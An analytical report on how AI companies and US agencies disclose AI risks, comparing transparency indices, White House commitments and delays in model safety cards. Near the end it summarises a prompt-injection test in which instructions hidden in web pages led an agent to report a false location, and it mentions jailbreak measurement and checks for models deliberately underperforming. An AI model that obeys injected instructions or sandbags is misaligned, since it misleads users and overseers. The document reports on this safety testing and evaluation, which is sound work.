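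Reclassification is more worrying when the system informs decisions about individuals. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including one that helps FBI field offices prioritise threats. Only eight uses moved in the other direction. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Agencies also decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories that OMB presumes to be. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, calling the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, argues that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

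The definition of "high-impact" matters because most government AI advises a person who makes the decision. In August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If other agencies follow that reading, the completion rate for high-impact uses could rise without any new assessments, because fewer uses would count as high-impact.

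By contrast, FedScoop found that very few agencies had a waiver, the formal exemption from the requirements, in use. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it had not classed the tool as high-impact. Agencies must justify a waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it. Reclassifying a use as not high-impact also requires written documentation if OMB presumes the use to be high-impact, but it removes all the requirements at once.

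The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one. It compiled an inventory in 2024 but kept it internal, and released its first public one in March 2026. Its officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that they could not determine why, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. Hansen, in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, adds that this was partly because officials believed they had nothing to report, although the agency was using at least one system that qualified.

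The US Small Business Administration's 2025 AI inventory lists seven uses, none labelled high-impact. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

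## Which companies follow through, and what do they have in common?

Two research teams, with some members in common, have scored AI companies on what they publish. One looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises to the White House, and the other measures how open companies are about their models in general. Of the six companies that appear in both rankings, IBM comes last on the White House promises and first on openness. Which companies follow through therefore depends a good deal on what they are supposed to publish.

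### Promises to the White House

Eight more companies joined the original seven signatories of the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The September version had a clearer scope because it covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model, rather than the industry's best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and searched what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments are vague. For example, it is hard to say what a company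 must do to "protect children".

A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise in private.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

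These totals include some points that companies did little to earn or lose. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed the watermarking indicators, while those that barely develop models could still lose points for not explaining how they protect them from theft. The average score for protecting models is also uncertain because it is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. The two figures differ because Palantir has no points for this commitment in the text but full marks in the table.

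The public reporting commitment, which has seven indicators, is the closest to risk documentation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and all but Apple named unsuitable uses. Only seven discussed societal risks, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. Model cards on Hugging Face have a similar gap, with developers describing training far more often than limitations.

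Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points. OpenAI had the highest total score but missed two of the seven, for limitations and appropriate uses. To earn the limitations point, a company had to describe weaknesses of the particular model rather than of AI in general.

Some companies had already said they had kept their promises, but Wang and colleagues did not accept the arguments from Meta or Salesforce. Meta argued that publishing information about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems.

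They make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Each commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Commitments should fit the company's role, so that a firm that mostly uses other companies' models does not promise to protect models it doesn't have.
- Companies should have to give the public evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing.

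The third recommendation would probably take companies little effort. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, although the company itself decides whether its actions are enough. None of the recommendations includes a penalty, so they would make broken promises easier to spot but might not reduce their number.

### Three editions of a transparency index

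The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that can be used to build many products. Researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on subjects ranging from the sources of training data to how many people use the model.

For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers gathered public information themselves. For the second, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked companies to submit reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods.

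| Edition | Companies scored | Who wrote the reports | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), researchers (6) | 41 | 95 |

The December 2025 edition is still the latest, and it has often been read as evidence of a steep decline. Stanford HAI announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites the 17-point fall as a sign that companies have not improved.

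But the averages are not comparable from year to year. Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method, because companies used their reports to release previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in broad terms, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

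The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the Index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Scores for the nine companies included in both years fell by five or six points on average, so most of the 17-point fall came from the change in the set of companies. The stricter indicators may explain part of that smaller fall.

Of the nine companies, IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, rose by 16. The other seven fell: Mistral by 37, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14 and the rest by less than ten.

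Some companies did withdraw information, whatever the averages show. Wan and colleagues compared the companies' answers on indicators that had stayed the same and found several clear cases:

- AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but gave no figure in 2025.
- OpenAI no longer named the company whose computers it used.
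- Amazon stopped disclosing how it numbers and replaces versions of its models.
- Mistral's flagship model in 2024 was free to download, but its 2025 flagship was not.

A company can lose a point without its disclosures becoming less useful. Meta lost one because it stopped stating how many chips it used to train its model, but it did report the total chip-hours, arguably a better measure of computing power.

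Companies also cut back on information about risk. Meta published the categories of harmful content it considered when building Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it published no equivalent and no technical report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how staff and software detect people who break the company's usage rules, but the card for its later model o3 included much less about this.

Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The researchers considered six of the other companies too important to leave out and wrote reports for them. They did not score the remaining ten, which included Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere, so the average excludes these companies. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer,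 and another said its team was too busy.

### What the higher-scoring companies have in common

The 2025 Index allows a rough test of several characteristics that might predict whether a company documents its models well. The table compares the average scores of companies with and without each characteristic. The last two columns cover only the ten indicators on risks and safeguards built into a model, such as whether the developer published risk evaluations at release.

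| Characteristic | Companies with it (of 13) | Average score: with | Average score: without | Risk and safeguard points: with | Risk and safeguard points: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | 68 | 29 | 60% | 23% |
| Wrote its own report | 7 | 54 | 25 | 50% | 17% |
| Flagship model is free to download | 5 | 50 | 35 | 36% | 34% |
| Signed the EU code of practice | 8 | 45 | 34 | 45% | 18% |
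| Belongs to the Frontier Model Forum | 5 | 38 | 42 | 46% | 28% |

(Wan and colleagues print two different scores for Anthropic and for Meta. These averages use 46 and 31, which fit the overall average.)

With only 13 companies, one unusual score can change a result. IBM scored 95, and the next-highest company, Writer, scored 72. Without IBM, companies whose models are free to download lead the others by 4 points instead of 15, and companies that signed the EU code lead by 4 instead of 11. Members of the Frontier Model Forum go from 4 points behind other companies to 4 points ahead.

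The difference between companies that sell to businesses and the rest is more robust. Without IBM it is still about 30 points.

#### Selling to businesses

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, took the top three places. Amazon, the fourth company in this group, came sixth. If the type of customer made no difference, a given group of four companies would have a 1.4% chance of taking all of the top three places. But Wan and colleagues compared companies in seven ways, so the chance of at least one result this striking was closer to 10%.

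They suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. A bank, for example, might want to know whether a model's training data infringed copyright, while someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably wouldn't ask.

This is plausible, but the companies differ in other ways. All four wrote their own reports, which raises scores. That can't fully explain their scores, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports and averaged only 36, compared with 68 for the four that sell to businesses.

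The size of the models may matter more. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for one of its Granite models, and Writer reported about $7–8 million for its own. Wan and colleagues note that companies disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to use the most of it. A company with a cheap model may have fewer secrets that competitors would want. Amazon, which sells mainly to businesses but also competes with the largest developers, scored 39, close to Google's 41.

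The scoring rules may also help companies that sell to businesses. In 2025 the researchers began giving credit to developers that said they lacked a piece of information and named who had it. IBM and Writer said they lacked data on how customers used their models. They earned 80% and 100% of the points for usage data, while the average was 25%.

The White House scores provide little support for the idea that business customers make companies more open. IBM's score there was average, and Salesforce and Cohere, which also sell mainly to businesses, scored 50% and 43%. One company that refused to take part in the Index argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers.

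Size and wealth do not explain the Index results either. Established technology companies averaged higher than start-ups, but two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored higher than every established company except IBM. Since Writer could answer most of the questions, Google presumably has the resources to do so too.

#### Writing one's own report

Companies that wrote their own reports scored more than twice as high as the others. Part of this difference comes from the method, because these companies could earn points by disclosing new information in their reports, while for the others the researchers could credit only what they found in public. Companies could also respond to their first scores, which raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points this way.

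Wan and colleagues tried to separate this effect from general openness by looking at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that had written reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap is proportionally much smaller here, which suggests that writing a report raises a company's score, but the companies that agreed to write one were more open to begin with.

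The increase is encouraging for anyone trying to get companies to publish more, even if it exaggerates how open they were before. Companies published new information when researchers gave them a list of questions and a deadline. But participation collapsed in the third edition, so asking may work only while companies see some benefit in answering.

A company that refuses to write a report may still document a lot. Anthropic did not write one in 2025, but it discussed its scores at length with the researchers and came fourth.

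#### Membership of the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In the White House study, its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. If membership were unrelated to scores, the chance of the members taking all six top places would be 1 in 8,008.

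The connection is therefore almost certainly real, but it doesn't show that joining the forum makes companies keep their promises. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum looks for companies with "a proven commitment to AI safety and security", so it selects partly for the behaviour that Wang and colleagues measured. It also admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Many of the non-members in the study, such as Adobe and Palantir, are not mainly model developers, and the commitments suited them less well.

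Companies also earned a point on one of the 30 indicators largely for being in the forum, because members share information about risks there. Removing that indicator only narrows the gap between members and non-members from about 34 points to 32.

On public reporting alone, the gap is 27 percentage points (81% versus 54%). IBM and Nvidia, which are not members, each earned six of the seven points, one more than OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta.

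The Index scored five members, and all finished between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. The members disclosed less than other companies about training data and computing power, and slightly more about their policies for users.

The two studies disagree less about risk. Forum members earned 46% of the Index's points for risks and safeguards, compared with 28% for non-members. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Forum members as a group are more open about what they do to prevent harm than about how they build their models.

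#### Signing early, signing the EU code and releasing models

The seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off. They think the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments.

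Early signing is also almost impossible to separate from membership in the Frontier Model Forum, because all six members signed in July. The only other July signatory was Inflection, which scored 37%, below the September average. That is only one company, but its score gives no reason to think that signing early matters by itself.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI can't have caused the higher scores in the 2025 Index, because the code came out when the researchers were already partway through their work. It is more likely that companies with better documentation found the code easier to sign. Even among signatories, scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI, which had signed only part of it. Mistral, the only company in the Index based in the EU, scored 18. (One leader of the Index also helped to write the code.)

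Whether a model is free to download appears to have little to do with how fully its developer documents its risks. Developers of downloadable models earned 36% of the points for risks and safeguards, compared with 34% for other developers. Among the developers of downloadable models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81 on the whole Index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are more prominent, averaged about 30.

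Changes within companies are further evidence against simple explanations. Researchers have scored six companies in all three editions of the Index.

| Company | Change in score, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | +41 |
| Amazon | +27 |
| Anthropic | +10 |
| Google | +1 |
| OpenAI | −13 |
| Meta | −23 |

Meta scored highest of all companies in 2023 and lowest of these six in 2025. It joined the Frontier Model Forum in between, and its flagship model was free to download in both years. The indicators changed for all six companies, so that change can't easily explain why Meta fell so far while AI21 Labs rose. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency. That is a fair reading, but it also means that a good record is only a weak guarantee of future transparency, because priorities can change.

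### Documentation after launch

Another study shows how much company rankings depend on the questions asked. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether nine companies tell the public when they change a model already in use. It scored them on 29 questions, covering topics such as version numbers, change logs and whether a safety evaluation identifies the exact version it tested. One researcher scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

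The table shows companies that appear in at least two of the three scorings.

| Company | White House promises (end of 2024) | Transparency Index (2025) | Changes after launch (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 62% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 54% |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 49% |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | Not scored |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 22% |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not scored |
| Cohere | 43% | Declined | 63% |
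| AI21 Labs | Not scored | 66 | 34% |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | 41% |
| Mistral | Not scored | 18 | 41% |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 41% |

Anthropic is the only company in the top four of all three scorings. Meta came last in the newest one, and AI21 Labs came second to last despite ranking high in the Index. Cohere, which had declined to take part in the Index, had the highest percentage by a narrow margin.

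Characteristics that seemed to matter elsewhere do little to predict these results. The four Frontier Model Forum members averaged 47%, and the other five companies averaged 44%. Cohere and AI21 Labs both sell mainly to businesses, yet they scored at opposite ends of the range.

Seven of the nine companies published numerical results from safety tests, but none of the nine gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model they were using was the one described in the company's safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

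There is even less evidence about a model's effects on the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations had disclosed about their models after release. The organisations include most of the large American developers, as well as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

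Partnership on AI, a non-profit, compared the leading organisations with the rest on four practices. The leaders had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models. Anthropic, for example, had published an analysis of a million conversations, according to Wan and colleagues. Partnership on AI rates the rest as "limited" on this practice in one table and "moderate" in another, so it is unclear how far behind they are. The leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and breaches of usage rules, while the rest had made limited progress. Both groups had made moderate progress in supporting research on social effects and in sharing feedback from users.

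The organisations again disclosed the most about the less awkward subjects. Partnership on AI found more public information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but little about how often models cause harm. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are.

Some of these gaps are hard for a developer to fill. A developer can study how people use a model it hosts, but it may never learn what they do with a model they download and run themselves. Offering a model as a free download lets outsiders examine it but can leave the developer with less to report about its effects.

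Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to disclose information privately. Governments may therefore learn more about a model's risks without the public learning any more.

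## How often do models launch without their safety reports?

Leading developers usually publish a system card or model card alongside a new frontier model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). They do so by custom, since neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for these reports.

### The launch record

The table measures delay from the day people outside the company could first use a model, even if only some customers had access.

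| Model | Launch | Card | Delay | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None at launch; later cited extra testing |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks | It was a preview |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | A day at most | – |
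| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | At least 34 days | None |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | None of its own | – | Same model as the one tested (implied) |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | – | Earlier tests applied |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | None | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | Same model as the one tested (implied) |
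| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | 7 April 2026 | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | None | – |

OpenAI published system cards for its newest models on the day they launched. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the release date Rojas (2026) gives in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The date on the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also matches the release date in Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing a 244-page card for a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

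Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon was probably on time as well. The company dates it 13 October 2026, the same day *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work on the model.

Six of the 13 launches in the table had a card within a day, three had a late one and four had none of their own. Most of these launches were either very prominent or the subject of complaints, so the counts don't give an overall failure rate. The table also has no Chinese models and nothing recent from Meta or xAI. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is less selective, found that only four of 13 developers had both tested their flagship model for risks before release and reported the results at release.

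The type of failure in the table changes over time. All three late cards date from 2025. Both of the 2026 models without a card were versions of a model that had one, so it is debatable whether the company needed to publish a separate card.

Delays are harder to measure for Google because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list gives the date of each card's latest update. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card appears under 27 June 2025, about ten weeks after the card first came out. OpenAI's page for the GPT-6.2 card has both a publication date and a change log, so delays are much easier to check.

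### Previews and limited releases

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It still called the model a "preview" and promised a more detailed technical report with the final version. It denied going back on its commitments.

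The White House promise covers "public releases" and makes no exception for previews. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have been a public release, since people could use it, with some limits, through two Google products, and Google was making it widely available to American college students. Google's better defence is that the promise has no deadline.

A preview may change before the final version and leave its model card out of date, which is a practical reason to wait. But Google states in its cards, including the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), that it may update them as a model improves. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a card straight away, even though it reached developers as a preview (Swagath, 2026, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*).

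A preview may also never become a final version, so a model may never get a card if Google waits for the final version before writing one. Google DeepMind's list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which the company released "as an experimental model only", according to a footnote.

OpenAI announced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in *Introducing deep research* (2025) and at first offered it only to Pro subscribers. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) 23 days later. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing" before the Pro launch and further testing before widening access. The company must therefore have had at least some results it could have published on launch day.

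Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, which no earlier card covered because OpenAI did not release o3 separately until April. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from the time, pointed out that OpenAI had published a card for the smaller o3-mini only two days before Deep Research launched. It found no information about safety testing for Deep Research and no explanation for the absence.

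Both delays disappear if they are measured from general availability. Google published its card while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, and OpenAI appears to have published its card as it widened access. The choice of starting date will matter more as companies release more models in stages. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google gave the model to selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on 10 November. A card published that day would be 13 days late if measured from the limited release, but on time if measured from the general release.

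Carbon was missing from a version of Google DeepMind's list of cards that includes an update from 5 November, eight days after the defenders got access. The company may have published a card elsewhere, or had one ready for 10 November.

Releasing a model in stages can be a sensible precaution. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so they could fix security weaknesses, and planned to open it to other paying users over the following days, but the model's card was ready on the first day. The Mythos card is further evidence that a company can document a model promptly while restricting who uses it.

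### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* quotes a spokesperson, who said the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Whether this broke the White House promise depends on what "current industry frontier" means. If it means the frontier in July 2023, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly covered, since OpenAI had advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. OpenAI's reading, that it means the frontier on the day of release, excludes GPT-4.1. That reading is defensible, but it also required less of OpenAI.

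The explanation is weaker as an argument about safety. A less capable model can cause more harm than a more capable one if its safeguards are easier to get round, so good results for o3 don't establish that GPT-4.1 is safe. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed certain risks, but below the level that would have blocked its release. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside the company could know whether the more capable GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

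A short supplement to the GPT-4o card might have been enough. OpenAI now publishes supplements for some updates. Its page *Deployment safety* lists addenda to the GPT-6 cards for GPT-6.1 Terra and for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna.

### Relying on an earlier model's tests

Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems, on 12 February 2026. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google for the risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, it added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

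Google's safety framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference may come from letting the model work longer on each problem, but the increase still seems large enough to count as material.

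Google may still have kept to the wording, because the passage Gallagher quotes requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. If the company did run additional tests, it finished the work but did not publish it. The public had only Google's assurance about the result.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days before its card appeared. Swagath describes the Deep Think upgrade as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the two are closely connected but doesn't show which model Deep Think users had.

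Google published a separate card for the previous generation of Deep Think, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), but its list has no equivalent for Gemini 3.

OpenAI appears to use a similar argument for its "Pro" models. It released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day but published a card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) first described this as the launch of an untested model. Mahajan and the co-author corrected the article after readers pointed out that Pro is probably the same model, using extra computation to generate several lines of reasoning and select the best. Earlier Pro models, back to at least o3-pro, also lacked cards.

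The argument for a shared card is that if a model is safe however people use it, running it several times and choosing the best answer should be safe too. That holds only if the original tests accounted for what people could do with much more computation. Mahajan and a co-author reply that the risk comes from the whole system, and that OpenAI sells Pro as a separate product at a much higher price because it performs better. They noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary version. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well without tools as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them.

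OpenAI has partly accepted this point. It tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology because the ordinary version was already near a risk threshold. According to 4o4 AI, a website that summarised the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tests that model's Pro version separately when the extra computation could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. This is a reasonable rule, but OpenAI decides when it applies. If a card has no Pro results, readers can't tell whether OpenAI judged the tests unnecessary or ran them and left them out.

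### No explanation, or no promise

xAI gave no reason for launching Grok 4 without a card, and its representatives did not answer Nolan's questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but did not give the results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 34 days after Nolan's article.

xAI had not signed the White House commitments. At Seoul it promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments, but set no date for doing so. In the meantime, people discovered that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. A model card might not have mentioned this, but it would at least have told users what xAI had tested. By September the company had also published a card for a faster and cheaper model. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*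 (2025) states that xAI evaluated the model's safety before release.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The 2025 Transparency Index credited four developers with reporting risk tests at release, and neither company was among them. Both companies let people download many of their models. Missing documentation is in one respect a bigger problem for a downloadable model, because the developer cannot recall the copies if someone later finds a serious danger.

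Outsiders can still thoroughly test a model that launches without a substantial card. Mahajan and the co-author were on a team evaluating Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, when they noticed the missing results for GPT-5.2 Pro. They suggest that one to three people at an existing organisation run a standard set of tests on every major model that launches without such a card. They expect cost to be the main obstacle. These tests could measure a model's capabilities but wouldn't show what its developer knew before the launch.

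### What published cards leave out

A model card published promptly can still lack detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called Gemini 2.5 Pro's six-page card "meager", partly because it lacked detailed results from attempts to make the model produce dangerous content. Bankston said Google might not have finished its tests or might be holding the results back until the full release, but readers could not tell from the card which was true.

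Meta's card for Llama 4, from the same month, was about as short. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares how companies describe their tests for dangerous capabilities, rated Meta's account of chemical, biological and similar risks as minimally detailed, with no numerical results. Meta mentioned tests designed by experts but did not describe them. Other developers gave a moderate amount of detail and compared their models' scores with those of humans and other AI systems.

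Google's documentation has grown a great deal since then, though much of it is outside the model card. The company published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on severe risks. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is about ten pages, longer than the entire first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. The report covers independent external testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform.

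Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. The GPT-6 Astra card has about 28 pages on whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was harder than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

But length is a poor measure of completeness. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises an outside review of the card for two later Anthropic models. The reviewers found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data and had added a safeguard that reduces performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. They thought the card made its claims sound easier to verify than they were and understated how serious the declines in safety were. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so they consider the problem industry-wide.

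The choice of test method can also hide a weakness. For Deep Research, OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, by averaging over a full set of known attacks. It chose not to report a measure based on only the most effective tenth of them, explaining that this was more sensitive to grading errors. That is a fair statistical reason, but a determined attacker will use whichever prompts work best. The average therefore probably overstates the model's safety against such an attacker, which readers can tell only because OpenAI described its method.

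Coverage of social effects tends to be narrower, as the White House scores showed. Deep Research's card has a section on bias, but it relies on a single test of stereotyping. The agent answered 95% of the clear questions correctly, but only 63% of the ambiguous ones for which the right answer was "unknown". These figures are little help in predicting what happens when someone uses the agent to research a job applicant or a tenant.

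### Agents without a card of their own

Missing documentation is harder to spot for agents, which combine a model with tools such as a web browser, because the model's card may not cover what can go wrong with the combination. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents under six headings, including evaluation and safety. It concentrates on the most widely used products, so it is useful for checking which major agents have a card but is a poor guide to smaller developers.

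Some agents have their own cards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that can operate a web browser and run code, and Google has a card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Deep Research's card illustrates what a model's card could miss. OpenAI tested the agent against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. The most successful attack that went beyond plain text made the agent put a false location in its answer in 5 of 27 attempts, and in 1 of 38 after OpenAI added protections. Text-only attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time before the protections and at most 0.5% afterwards.

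A model that never reads web pages isn't exposed to attacks hidden in them, so its card would have no reason to include a test for such attacks. OpenAI warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than the ones it had tried. It published that warning 23 days after Pro subscribers began using the agent to read web pages.

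## Have companies published and kept to their safety frameworks?

The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, though not system cards. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, so it is possible to check which companies published on time. It is harder to establish whether companies have since followed their frameworks, because each company usually judges its own compliance.

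### How many companies published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. By March 2025, its list of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six other signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put the remaining two between these groups. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

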